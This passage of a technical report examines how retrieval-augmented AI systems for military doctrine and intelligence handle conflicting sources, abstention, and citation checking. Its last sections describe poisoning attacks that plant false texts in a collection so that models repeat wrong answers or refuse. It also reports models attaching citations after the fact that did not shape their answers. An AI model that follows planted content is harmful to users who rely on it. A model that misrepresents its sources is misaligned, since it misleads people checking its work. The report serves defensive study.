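| 1 | 1 | 65% | 43% |
| 2 | 2 | 75% | 63% |
| 2 | 1 | 91% | 86% |
| 2 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Adding a single passage that supported GPT-4's own answer raised how often it kept that answer from 9 to 50 percent, even though two passages still opposed it. For the convoy question, this suggests that a superseded manual in the prompt is most harmful when the model has also learned the old rule. The same effect may have contributed to the errors that Ouyang and colleagues found with outdated Wikipedia passages, since the models had probably seen earlier versions of those articles in training.

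### Why correcting one error increases the other

Wu and colleagues tried to make the models better at rejecting false passages. Their software compared the model's confidence in its answer with the passage to its confidence in its answer without it, and kept the answer that ranked higher relative to its own usual range. GPT-4o then followed 21 percent of false passages instead of 61 percent. But it ignored 17 percent of true ones, up from 4 percent. (The paper reports these errors as shares of both kinds of conflict together, which halves each figure.)

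Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the passages are wrong. Suppose that in 100 conflicts between a vetted library and the model's memory, the library is right 95 times:

- Without the correction, the model follows about 3 of the 5 false passages and ignores about 4 of the 95 true ones, which makes 7 errors.
- With the correction, it follows about 1 false passage and ignores about 16 true ones, which makes 17.

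At these rates, the correction reduces errors only if the passages are wrong in more than about a quarter of the conflicts. That is unlikely for current manuals from the issuing headquarters but could easily be true of raw reports from doubtful sources or documents that an enemy has planted.

A restricted system is also meant to report what its documents say, even when they are wrong. If a manual misprints a figure and the model cites the manual but gives the correct figure from memory without saying so, the answer is correct but misgrounded, because the cited source does not support it. It would be better for the system to report the manual's figure and flag the disagreement. A builder could find such disagreements by running each question with and without the passages, then send any differences to the office that owns the document. This check will catch only errors in material that resembles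 the model's training text, so it may find a misprint in a public manual but not a false grid reference in a secret report.

### Context-aware decoding

A builder who wants the passages to win can change how software chooses each token. Shi and colleagues (2023) proposed one such method, context-aware decoding, in *Trusting Your Evidence*. For every token, software runs the model twice, once with the passages in the prompt and once without. It then combines the two sets of token scores, which engineers call logits:

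*score = (1 + a) × logit with passages − a × logit without passages*

The builder chooses *a*, and at zero the method has no effect. Higher values favour tokens that the passages made more likely and penalise tokens that were already likely without them.

In the convoy example, suppose the model has memorised 50 metres, but the retrieved passage gives 100 metres and also mentions 300 metres for vehicles carrying ammunition. The logits here are invented.

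| Token | Logit with passages | Logit without | Score at *a* = 0.5 | Score at *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (retrieved) | 2.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 50 (memorised) | 2.2 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 300 (another rule) | 0.5 | −4.0 | 2.75 | 5.0 |

Without the method, 50 scores higher than 100, at 2.2 to 2.0. At *a* = 0.5, the score for 100 is 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0 = 3.0, and the score for 50 is 1.5 × 2.2 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.8, so the retrieved figure, 100, now scores higher. If these were the only two candidates, the probability of 100 would rise from 45 to 77 percent.

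The last row shows the danger of setting *a* too high. The model gave 300 a very low score without the passage, so the formula boosts it heavily for a modest rise when the passage is added. At *a* = 1 it scores highest, and the answer contains a number that is in the manual but belongs to a different rule.

Context-aware decoding roughly doubles the computation for each answer. It also requires access to the logits, which companies that host commercial models often do not provide in full. Above all, it increases the passages' influence on the answer even when they are wrong. If the search returned the 2019 edition to a model that had learned the 2025 rule, the method would make the model more likely to give the outdated figure of 50 metres.

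### Training a model to follow or reject passages

Training can have a similar effect without running the model twice. Longpre and colleagues added their edited passages to the training set, so that the model learned to give whatever answer the passage contained. The memorization ratio fell from 30 percent to 3 percent on the original training questions, and from 9 percent to under 1 percent on a set of news questions.

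The researchers then tested the model on unedited passages. Its accuracy rose from 33 to 40 percent on questions whose answers were absent from the training set, and from 21 to 26 percent on the news questions, but fell from 71 to 65 percent on the training questions. This is probably a good trade-off for a doctrine system, which should not be answering from memory. However, the training did not teach the model to recognise false passages.

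In *Finetune-RAG*, Lee, Lin and Tan (2025) trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B to do the opposite and ignore false passages. They collected 1,653 examples, each with a question, a true passage and a plausible but fictitious one, and trained the model to answer from the true passage alone. After only 20 training steps, GPT-4o judged 98 percent of the test answers accurate, up from 77 percent.

That is an impressive gain from a small amount of data, but the test had only about 165 questions. Its fictitious passages also came from the same collection as those in training, so the model may have partly learned to recognize that collection's invented text. An old edition of a manual would lack those signs because people wrote it in the same style as the new one. The training was also unstable at first. In a version that marked off the passages with tags, accuracy fell from 79 to 53 percent after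 two steps and then recovered, so anyone who stops such training early should test the result carefully.

A military system can choose between two passages more reliably by using the labels stored with each passage than by relying on the model's general skill at spotting fiction. A builder could train the model on pairs of real editions and reward it for following the edition whose dates cover the question.

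### A model trained on doctrine

The CamoGPT engineer expected a model trained on the Army's own material to handle its doctrine much better. In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach with public documents. The team, from two Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, started with Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba. They trained it on about 107 million tokens of American manuals, regulations and other government publications, then on 255,000 question-and-answer pairs drawn from doctrine and ten years of official defence news. Finally, they trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones.

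The finished model, Salute-LLM, correctly answered 86 percent of 973 multiple-choice questions on doctrine and defence news. The ordinary Qwen3-8B answered 77 percent correctly, or 81 percent when it could retrieve passages. Salute-LLM was also about ten times faster than the version with retrieval.

These results do not show that training can replace retrieval. The researchers kept every passage they used to write a test question out of both the search index and Salute-LLM's training data. The comparison was therefore fair, but it measured how well retrieval works when the best source is missing. A working doctrine system would normally contain that source.

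One published example shows how a model's weights become dated. When Qwen3-8B was asked, without passages, about an argument by Secretary Hegseth on military careers, it objected that the person associated with such discussions was Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin, "not Secretary Hegseth". Austin had left office in January 2025.

Training on doctrine only postpones this problem. Park and colleagues list their sources as of 17 March 2026, and Salute-LLM presumably learned the editions that were online when they collected the documents, though they did not test this. If the Army replaces a manual next year, the model will still have learned the old rule. It may have learned even older rules, because the researchers filtered documents for relevance, usefulness and clean text, but not for whether they were still in force. They also removed near-duplicate passages, so if two editions differed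 by one number, they could have discarded the newer one.

The earlier experiments suggest another risk, though this too is an inference. Models were more likely to keep a memorised answer when they were confident in it or had seen the question in training. A model trained heavily on a manual might therefore be more likely than a general-purpose model to keep giving the old rules when shown the next edition. Anyone who combines a doctrine-trained model with retrieval should ask it about rules that changed after its training date, include the new rule in the prompt, and count how often it gives the old one. Park and colleagues release their model only for research and advise against using it in real operations.

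### When approved passages disagree

Two passages can also contradict each other, which is common even in collections that many people maintain. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) cites research in which real Wikipedia passages supported incompatible answers and language models helped find such contradictions for people to review. A doctrine office could run a similar search on its manuals before loading them.

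The right response depends on why the passages disagree. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) had people read the top ten Google results for each question and label the type of conflict. Some results differed because one was newer than another, some because their authors held different opinions, and some only appeared to conflict because each gave part of the answer. If two editions of a manual disagree, the system should apply the one in force. If two analysts disagree about an enemy's intentions, picking the newer assessment would hide real uncertainty, so the answer should present both with their grades.

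Some apparent conflicts come from shared names. *Who's Who* (2024) built a test from Wikipedia articles about different people or things that share a name, with questions about details such as occupation or date of birth. Each article is correct about its own subject. Two villages with the same name can cause similar confusion in a military collection, and a model might combine the bridge in one with the garrison in the other. The system needs to ask which village the user means, or give both answers with their grid references.

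The order of conflicting passages can change some models' answers. Xie and colleagues gave PaLM 2, a Google model, one passage supporting the answer it had given without any documents and one contradicting it. PaLM 2 chose its original answer 39 percent of the time when the supporting passage came first and 72 percent when it came second. GPT-4's answers barely changed. A builder can test for this by running the same question with the passages in reverse order. If the answer changes, the system should show both passages to the user, because their order in the search results is no reason to prefer one.

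A text can also contradict a database. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) presents a test based on disagreements between written passages and a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between named things. Many headquarters keep unit locations in a database and the reports behind them in a document store. If an operator updates only one, the model receives conflicting locations from two official sources.

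### When the passages do not contain the answer

Xie and colleagues also asked models questions that the models could answer from memory, but supplied only irrelevant passages. A restricted system should abstain in this case. With one irrelevant passage, ChatGPT chose "uncertain" 72 percent of the time, gave its memorised answer 10 percent of the time and gave an answer suggested by the passage 18 percent of the time. The much smaller Llama 2 7B chose "uncertain" just 1 percent of the time and took an answer from the passage 92 percent of the time.

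The researchers listed "uncertain" among the possible answers, which makes abstaining easier than in an ordinary conversation. The worst errors did not come from the model's memory, and a check that only confirmed that the answer appeared somewhere in the prompt would have missed most of Llama 2's mistakes.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren and colleagues (2024) separated failures of this kind from failures to read a good passage. They call the retrieved text sufficient if someone could construct a plausible answer to the question from it. This test doesn't need an existing answer, unlike an entailment check, which tests whether a passage supports a particular claim. They used a language model to label the text for each question as sufficient or insufficient and compared the errors in the two groups.

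The stronger models of the time, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, did well when the text was sufficient but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it was not. Smaller models often made errors or abstained even with sufficient text. A more capable model therefore avoids many reading errors but may still answer when it should not.

Passages that lacked enough information to answer a question sometimes still helped a model answer correctly when it could not do so without any text. A restricted system should still withhold such an answer, because part of it comes from the model's training.

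### Setting an abstention threshold

Software can enforce abstention by scoring each answer and withholding any that score below a threshold. Joren and colleagues based this score on the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence. Among the questions the models still answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2 to 10 percent.

A higher threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions that the system answers. In this invented example, a system receives 100 questions and would get 80 right if it answered them all.

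| Minimum score | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 10 | 12.5% | 10 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 4 | 6.7% | 24 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 1 | 3.3% | 51 |

The best threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. If a wrong answer does five times the harm of an abstention, the total harm with no threshold is 20 × 5 = 100. With a threshold of 0.7, it is 4 × 5 for wrong answers plus 40 for abstentions, or 60, the lowest in the table. If a wrong answer is 20 times as harmful, 0.9 is the best choice. A recruiting chatbot and a system that answers questions about minefields should therefore use different thresholds, even if they run on the same model.

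A model's confidence alone is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In the ClashEval tests, Llama 3 gave its closed-book answers an average probability of 73 percent, but only 23 percent of them were right. Longpre and colleagues found that conflicts between a passage and the model's training usually lowered its confidence, which would help a confidence threshold catch them. But the effect was weakest when the model ignored the edited passage and repeated a memorised answer from its training questions, which is the error that matters most to a restricted system. In those cases, confidence fell only 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

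A restricted system should first check whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question, separately from the model's confidence. If the passages are insufficient, the system should abstain, however confident the model is. A single score combining the two could let high confidence based on training make up for missing evidence.

### Partial answers and missing reports

Often the passages contain only part of what the user needs. Suppose a planner asks whether a company's recovery vehicle can cross a damaged bridge. The search returns a report that the bridge is now class 40, but nothing on the vehicle's class. The model may recall a class from training, perhaps for an older and lighter version of the vehicle, and write that the vehicle can cross. The answer looks grounded because it cites the bridge report, but no passage supports the vehicle class it relies on.

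Rather than abstain altogether, the model would do better to give the bridge's class, with its citation, and state that the retrieved documents do not include the vehicle's class. To produce such replies reliably, a builder can have the software split the question into the facts it requires and check whether the retrieved passages supply each one. The system can then search again for any missing fact before it reports a gap.

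An abstention should also be worded so that it does not read as a finding. If a planner asks whether a road is mined and the passages do not mention mines, an accurate reply is "The retrieved passages contain no information about mines on this road." "No mines are reported on this road" sounds like a finding, but the system has examined perhaps five passages, and a report of mines may be in the sixth, under the road's other name, or on a network that the system cannot search. The reply should also list which collections the system searched and the date of the newest report it found.

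## Checking that each citation supports its claim

Lawyers who followed the links in the legal tools' answers found real cases, but some of those cases did not support the claims that cited them. Software can catch some of these errors by comparing each claim with the cited text before a user sees the answer.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for what the user intends to do. Conventional displays often show only that the source exists. Of the three checks, the second is the easiest for software to take over from the reader.

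### Splitting an answer into claims

A typical check has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into single claims.
2. Software finds the passage cited for each claim.
3. A checker runs an entailment check on the claim and the passage.
4. If the passage does not support the claim, the system corrects the claim, removes it or flags it for the user.

The first step, splitting the answer into claims, is harder than it looks because each claim must make sense on its own. *eTracer* (2026), which describes a system for tracing answers to their sources, defines a claim as an atomic, independent and verifiable fact. The software has to rewrite "It must be 100 metres", for example, as "Convoy vehicles must keep 100 metres apart on unpaved roads", because nobody can check the original without knowing what "it" is.

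Splitting too finely also causes errors, so a permission and its conditions should stay in one claim. For example, a rule may allow crews to refuel helicopters with the engines running if a fire team is present. If the software splits this into "crews may refuel with the engines running" and "a fire team is present", the first claim is too broad and the second is not a rule.

In the third step, the checker has to account for who made each statement. If a report says that a truck driver said the battalion had left, it supports "a driver said the battalion had left", but not "the battalion has left". A checker that relies mainly on similar wording would pass both. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) checks each unit of an answer against the cited source and also records whether that source is credible. A military system could likewise show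 the analyst's grade beside each claim, so that users can see when a claim rests on a single D4 report.

The last step, correcting or removing claims, can itself make an answer worse. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues that long medical answers need to be validated, traced and corrected claim by claim. But a model can introduce a new error when it rewrites a claim, so the system has to check the new version too. Removing a claim is even riskier if it states an exception, because the answer may then give a permission without its limit. It is safer to leave conditions, prohibitions and warnings in place and flag them.

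### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced a benchmark called ALCE and two measures that researchers still use. Citation recall is the share of claims whose cited passages support them:

*citation recall = claims that their cited passages support / all claims*

If a claim has several citations, the checker joins the passages and evaluates them together. A claim without a citation scores zero. ALCE treats each sentence as one claim.

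Citation precision is the share of citations that are useful:

*citation precision = useful citations / all citations*

A citation is useful only if its claim passes the recall test and the citation is relevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not support the claim on its own and the other cited passages support the claim without it.

Suppose a system gives a pilot five claims from a manual on refuelling. The manual and the answer are invented.

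| Claim | Cited paragraphs | Do they support it? | Useful citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews may refuel with the engines running if a fire team is present | 4-12 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| That permission does not apply within 300 metres of stored ammunition | 4-12, 4-47 | Yes, together | 2 of 2 |
| A fire team has two soldiers | 4-15, 4-20 | Yes, but 4-20 is about hoses | 1 of 2 |
| Crews must ground the aircraft before connecting the hose | None | No citation | 0 of 0 |
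| Passengers must stand 50 metres away | 4-18 | No, it gives 30 metres | 0 of 1 |

Three of the five claims pass, so citation recall is 60 percent. Four of the six citations are useful, so citation precision is 67 percent.

The second claim passes only because ALCE joins the passages. Paragraph 4-12 does not mention ammunition, and 4-47 states only that 4-12 does not apply near ammunition, not what 4-12 permits. Checking each passage separately would flag this claim, which is the one the pilot most needs. The fourth claim may well be true and appear elsewhere in the manual, but the pilot has no paragraph to look up.

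Neither measure penalises omissions. An answer with only the first claim would score 100 percent on both, even though it leaves out the exception. Gao and colleagues tested a similar shortcut by copying the first two sentences of the top passage and citing that passage. The citation scores were almost perfect, but the answers left out much of what the questions asked for, so ALCE scores correctness separately.

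### How often citations support their claims

ALCE contains 3,000 questions from three sources and uses a model with 11 billion weights to check whether the cited passages support each claim. On one set of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT with five retrieved passages reached a citation recall of 74 percent and a precision of 73 percent. On questions that called for longer explanations, even the best models' answers lacked complete support about half the time.

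Generating four answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest citation recall raised ChatGPT's average recall from 74 to 85 percent. Part of that gain is automatic, since the same measure chose the answers and scored them, but Gao and colleagues report that human raters also saw an improvement. The share of correct answers did not rise. The models date from 2023, so the rates are out of date, but the result is still a useful warning that better citations don't necessarily mean more correct answers.

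The SourceCheckup study tested whether the sources that models cited supported each medical statement. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, valid links did not guarantee that an answer was fully supported, even when the model used retrieval. Scores for whole answers are usually lower than scores for individual statements. If sources support 90 percent of statements and each answer contains five, only about 59 percent of answers will be fully supported, assuming that errors are independent. A vendor that reports the statement score and a tester who reports the answer score may therefore give very different figures for the same system.

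Consumer search tools do worse than that illustration. Earth.com's *AI generated search tool answers are frequently filled with errors* reports on DeepTRACE, a 303-query audit led by Pranav Narayanan Venkit of Salesforce AI Research. In ordinary search modes, between a quarter and nearly half of claims lacked support, depending on the tool. In one tool's long research reports, 97.5 percent did. These tools search the open web, so a system with a few clean manuals should do better, but the audit shows that having many citations is weak evidence that an answer's claims are supported.

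A builder also can't leave the checking to users. An exploratory study in *eTracer* found that checking answers through ordinary citations was slow and laborious, and made people's checks less accurate. Citing the exact sentence instead of a passage of several hundred words should reduce that work.

### Citations added after the answer

ALCE also included a test in which ChatGPT answered without seeing any documents, and software then cited the best-matching passage for each sentence. These answers were almost as accurate as those written with retrieved passages (38 percent against 40), but citation recall fell from 74 to 27 percent because the sentences were not based on the documents.

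In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) examined a version of this problem that is harder to detect. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the model to write it. A model may already have an answer from training and then attach a passage that happens to agree with it, which they call post-rationalization. The model may also attach a passage that merely contains the right word, for example by citing a passage about Berlin's nightlife for the claim that Berlin is Germany's capital.

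The researchers tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They first collected its answers to questions answerable from Wikipedia. They then took a short phrase from an answer, usually two to four tokens long, added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" at the end of an unrelated text is not evidence for anything, so a reliable system should not cite it.

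When they added the phrase to a random document, the model cited that document 12 percent of the time. The rate was 57 percent for documents that the model had rated relevant but never cited, and 55 percent for documents that it had already cited for something else.

These rates show that the model often chose citations by matching words. They are weaker evidence that its answers came from memory, because the model could have read the right passage and then cited the wrong one. The experiment also tested only a compressed version of one model, and Wallat and colleagues call for tests on other models.

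Whether a model took a claim from the cited document or added the citation afterwards matters once the documents change, though it hardly matters to a planner who opens the cited paragraph and finds the claim there. If a model has memorised 50 metres for the convoy rule and attaches the 2019 manual afterwards, it will pass every citation check until the 2025 edition replaces that manual. It may then go on answering 50 metres. The difference also matters to an intelligence analyst, because a model that starts from a conclusion and looks for support may pass over a report with evidence against it.

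A builder can test whether the model uses the text it cites by changing a figure in a private copy of the documents, say from 100 metres to 120. If the model still answers 100 and cites the altered paragraph, it did not take its answer from that paragraph.

### Three kinds of checker

The simplest checker is a general-purpose model that judges whether a passage supports a claim. It needs no special training, but it adds computation to every answer. A smaller model trained only for this task needs less computation and can run on an isolated network.

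Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGuard*, trained such a checker from Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. They filtered 250,000 web documents to 86,024, then had a larger model rewrite each one in a new style and generate a claim about it. Half the claims followed from the document, and the rest either contradicted it or added something it did not contain. Two other models helped filter the training examples, so the process needed no human labelling. The finished checker gives a verdict and a short justification that cites the document.

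They compared checkers by balanced accuracy:

*balanced accuracy = (share of unsupported claims caught + share of supported claims passed) / 2*

The table gives results on RAGTruth, a set of human-labelled answers from RAG systems, and the average over all 11 datasets in the benchmark. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Checker | Billions of weights | RAGTruth | Average of 11 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
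| Qwen3-32B, general | 32 | 85.9% | 77.6% |
| MiniCheck, trained | 7 | 84.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, general | Not published | 86.1% | 77.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, trained | 8 | 82.2% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o, general | Not published | 84.3% | 75.9% |
| HalluGuard, trained | 4 | 84.0% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, general | 4 | 83.7% | 73.8% |

A score of 84 percent means that the rates of missed errors and false alarms average 16 percent. On the full benchmark, that average is more than 22 percent for every checker in the table. No checker scored above 61 percent on ExpertQA, which draws its questions from specialists in many fields. This suggests that checkers would also do poorly on technical manuals, though none of the datasets contains military documents.

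The small checkers do about as well as the large models, which matters for a headquarters without access to commercial services. But training Qwen3-4B to produce HalluGuard added only 0.3 points on RAGTruth and 1.9 on average, so much of HalluGuard's ability was already in the base model. The general models in the table have successors, which a buyer should also test as judges.

HalluGuard labels a claim "hallucinated" whether the source contradicts it or doesn't cover it. A military system would do better to use separate labels, because an answer that contradicts the manual is wrong about it, but when the cited passage doesn't cover a claim, another search might find one that does.

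A third kind of checker examines the computation inside the model that wrote the answer. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces how much each fragment of an answer depends on each earlier piece of text. Fragments that departed from the documents tended to depend more on what the model had just written and less on the retrieved passages. A small trained model uses these dependencies to flag suspect fragments, and the system rejects the answer if the share of flagged fragments exceeds a chosen limit.

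Hu and colleagues report better overall results than earlier methods on two test sets, one of them RAGTruth. Their method is attractive because it tests for the dependence that Wallat and colleagues found missing. It requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial services, but an army that hosts open models could use it. The RAGTruth answers came from Llama models with 7 and 13 billion weights, so a builder would have to retest the method on the system's own model.

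### What a good checker still misses

Consider a checker that misses 10 percent of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5 percent of supported ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 92.5 percent, well above anything in the table. Its value depends on how many unsupported claims there are among the 1,000 it checks:

| Unsupported claims | Caught | Missed | Supported claims wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right | Unsupported share of unflagged claims |
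|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 49 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 45 | 67% | 1.2% |
| 300 | 270 | 30 | 35 | 89% | 4.3% |

In the middle row, checking takes a few seconds of computing and cuts the share of unsupported claims from 10 percent to about 1 percent. But as the underlying system improves, a larger share of the warnings are false. With only 20 unsupported claims, nearly three in four warnings are false, and users may learn to ignore them.

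The checker is more likely to make an error somewhere in a whole answer than on a single claim. If an answer has 20 claims, each with a 10 percent chance of lacking support, there is about an 18 percent chance that the checker misses at least one unsupported claim. If all 20 claims are supported, there is a 64 percent chance that it wrongly flags at least one.

A checker with error rates closer to the measured ones would do worse. If both error rates were 16 percent and 100 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, it would miss 16 unsupported claims and wrongly flag 144 supported ones, so only 37 percent of its flags would be right.

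A checker run twice on the same citation will probably make the same mistake both times, so the second run does not square the error rate. Similarly, if a model misreads a sentence while writing an answer, such as a losing party's argument in a court opinion, it is likely to misread that sentence again when checking the answer. A checker from a different developer may share fewer of these mistakes.

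### A contractor's checker for Army doctrine

*HemingwAI* (Adams and Banerjee, 2026) describes a checker that the contractor ASRC Federal tried on Army manuals and presented at the Naval Postgraduate School's 2026 acquisition research symposium. The software works with any language model and can run on an isolated network. It breaks an answer into three-part claims, searches the reference documents for evidence on each, and labels the claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Users see the labels as coloured highlights with links to the relevant page.

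In a live demonstration, the model expanded PIR as "Productive Intelligence Requirement". The checker marked this as a contradiction and linked to the paragraph with the right term, Priority Intelligence Requirements. Page links were added because testers had found it too slow to search manuals of several hundred pages.

The evidence for HemingwAI's accuracy is thin. On random samples of 100 answers from a public benchmark, it detected hallucinations 11 to 21 percent better than Llama 3.2 did when simply asked. In samples of that size, an accuracy of 70 percent has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Adams and Banerjee do not say which size of Llama 3.2 they used. If it was the smallest, the baseline may have been easy to beat, since that version did no better than guessing in the public leaderboard results that Bergeron and colleagues reproduce.

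For the military documents, the paper reports strong agreement with experts but doesn't give the number of questions or the error rates. The experts and the authors all worked for ASRC Federal, which has an interest in selling the product. An independent test on the same manuals would be much stronger evidence.

The confidence score is the share of claims for which the system found support, not the probability that the answer is right. In one answer, the system verified 18 of 22 claims and displayed a confidence of 81.8 percent. The four remaining claims might be trivial, or one of them might be central to the question.

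Another answer compared the October 2022 and March 2025 editions of FM 3-0, the field manual on operations, and scored 100 percent. But the company's list of manuals used includes neither edition. Either the list is incomplete, or the software matched claims about these editions to text in other publications. HemingwAI looks for evidence after the model has answered, so its links can show that some document agrees with a claim, but not that the model used that document.

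### Answering only in quotations

The strictest option is to let the system answer only in verbatim quotations, each with a page reference. Software can then compare every quotation with the stored file, character by character, without judging meaning. In an even safer design, the model chooses sentence numbers and software copies the sentences and page numbers, so the model never writes the quoted text.

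In *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, Kovacs, Schmitt and Recski (2025) describe a similar system they built for questions about patients' records. It selects relevant sentences from the clinical notes, a model drafts a template for the answer, and software inserts the selected sentences word for word. The model can still introduce errors through the template, so their claim that this method prevents hallucinations is too strong. For example, a heading such as "Permitted at this site:" could be false even if every sentence below it is an exact quotation. The system beat a baseline with 70 billion weights in a shared test but scored 42 percent, which suggests that selecting the right sentences was still difficult.

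An exact quotation can also fail to support the conclusion drawn from it. In *Show Your Work*, Windisch tested models that had to supply verbatim quotations as evidence for their answers about biomedical texts. Depending on the model, software found the quotations in the source in 83 to 91 percent of runs. But the evidence supported only 48 to 79 percent of the answers that included it. Keeping only the supported answers improved accuracy but left more questions unanswered.

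When answering the pilot at the refuelling point, the system could quote paragraph 4-12 word for word, with the right page number, and still omit 4-47. Shorter quotations make this problem worse because they can cut off an "unless" clause at the end of a sentence. Quoting whole paragraphs, and the paragraphs that cite them, makes answers longer but keeps more of the conditions.

A quotation would also match the file if it repeated a prisoner's claim without naming him, or gave the convoy distance from the superseded 2019 manual. The user could notice these problems if the system printed the speaker, the analyst's grade and the dates the document was in force beside each quotation.

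Quotation works well for questions where the exact wording matters, such as when troops may fire or how far apart to store ammunition. It is much less useful to a commander who wants twenty reports condensed into a page.

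## False documents in the holdings

A forged report can have the right reference number, sit in the right folder and match every quotation that a system takes from it. Security researchers call it poisoning when someone places false content in the holdings so that the system retrieves and repeats it. Citation checks don't catch this, because they compare an answer with its source, and here the source is false.

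### How false content gets in

Most obviously, an insider with permission to add files can upload a forgery or alter a genuine document. An outsider who steals the insider's password can do the same. Many collections also import documents automatically from other databases, so an attacker who takes over one of these feeds can add false documents without access to the RAG system. An attacker can also edit a web page or a partner's report before anyone collects it.

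Some false content enters the holdings without an attacker. In the Army staff exercise, for example, any unsupported claim in the model's summaries could have gone back into the system as a source.

Adversaries also write false material for intelligence agencies to collect. In June 1944 Juan Pujol García, a double agent working for Britain, told German intelligence that the Normandy landings were a diversion from a larger attack near Calais. The Germans considered him one of their best sources. In a modern system, his report would have been authentic, correctly filed and highly graded, even though its main claim was false.

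| Route | Doctrine library | Intelligence holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Insider or stolen account | Administrators can compare a file with the issuer's copy | Often no second copy exists |
| Compromised feed | Few feeds, with occasional updates | Many feeds, some from partners, with constant updates |
| Altered upstream source | Rare, since the issuer writes the text | A constant risk with news and social media |
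| Machine-written summary filed as a record | Unlikely to pass formal approval unnoticed | Easy, since staff file summaries every day |
| Material written to be collected | Almost none | Expected |

### The PoisonedRAG experiment

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiment on this problem in *PoisonedRAG*. They assumed an attacker who could not read the collection or query the model, but who knew the exact question a user would ask and could add five short texts aimed at it. In the harder version of the test, the attacker knew nothing about the search software.

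The researchers took 100 questions from each of three public question sets and chose a wrong answer for each question. The attack succeeded if that answer appeared in the system's reply.

| Question set | Genuine texts in the collection | Success with PaLM 2 | Success with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% | 93% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% | 92% |

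In the smallest collection, the five texts planted for each question made up about one in every 536,000 texts. The collection's size gave little protection because the model received only the five passages that the search retrieved.

For an attack to succeed, the search must retrieve the planted text for the target question, and the text must lead the model to the wrong answer. On the Natural Questions dataset, the search always retrieved planted texts that matched the question but contained no false answer, yet the attack succeeded only 3 percent of the time. Planted texts that contained the false answer but were not adapted to the search made up about half of the retrieved texts, and the attack succeeded 69 percent of the time.

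The headline figures come from an extreme case. The system retrieved five passages and the researchers had planted five, so on Natural Questions about 96 percent of the retrieved text was false. The attack succeeded less often when the system retrieved more than five passages. The experiment therefore mostly measured how reliably models report a claim found in nearly all the retrieved passages, which is what a restricted system is built to do.

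### Larger collections and newer models

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the attack with GPT-4o-mini, and it succeeded on 62 percent of the Natural Questions set. They then twice added more passages containing the correct answers, and the success rate fell to 11 percent after the first addition and 3 percent after the second.

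In the original collection, the search usually found only one correct passage per question, which left room in the results for planted ones. Several true passages on the same point protected the larger collections. A patrol's only report on a bridge lacks the protection of a safety rule that appears in three manuals.

Some attacks depend less on outnumbering the true passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which needs only one planted text per question. A variant succeeded 88, 50 and 20 percent of the time when Zhang and colleagues tested it on the same three collections.

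Planted text can also make a system refuse to answer. Three attacks of this kind succeeded on 59 to 87 percent of questions in the original collection, but on no more than 5 percent after its first expansion. A restricted system is supposed to abstain when it lacks evidence, so its users might not find a refusal suspicious.

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested more recent models with a single planted passage of at most 100 words. The table averages the results over three question sets, with no defences in place.

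| Model | PoisonedRAG, one text | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 84% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 79% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 52% | 52% |

Newer models were not consistently safer. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-4o against all three attacks, and GPT-5.5 was still very vulnerable to CorruptRAG, which presents the false answer as a recent update. A model's training gives it little basis for rejecting a claim that something has just changed.

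The scoring may overstate the problem. A reply counted as a success for the attacker if it contained the wrong answer anywhere, even if the model mentioned that answer only to reject it.

*Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) used a more realistic collection, a copy of a private knowledge base that AI agents consult while solving computer security challenges. A single false write-up could change what an agent did. When the poisoning failed, the agent had often retrieved the false text but rejected it. Whether the poisoning worked depended partly on whether the agent could reach evidence against the claim. A security agent can test a claim about a program by running the program, but a planning assistant has no comparable way to test a claim that a field is free of mines.

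### Controlling who can add documents

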